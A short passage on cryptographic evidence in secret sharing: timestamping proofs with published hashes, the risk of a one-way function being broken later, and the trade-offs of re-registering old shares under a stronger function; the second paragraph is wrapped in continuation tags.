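An owner who obtains a proof should timestamp it immediately, for example by publishing a hash of it. If the one-way function is later broken, she can show that her evidence predates the public break. Bob can still argue that a forger knew of the weakness years earlier, since whoever finds it first may keep it secret.

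The delay between a theft and its discovery makes this worse. A share that leaves Bob's server in 2027 might surface in 2032, and the accusation would depend on a function chosen five years earlier. Dealing new shares with a better function doesn't strengthen the evidence about old ones. While the old function is still sound, the holders could register their old points again under the better one and prove in zero knowledge that the points are the same. But they would have to keep old shares they would otherwise delete, and a thief could steal those as well.
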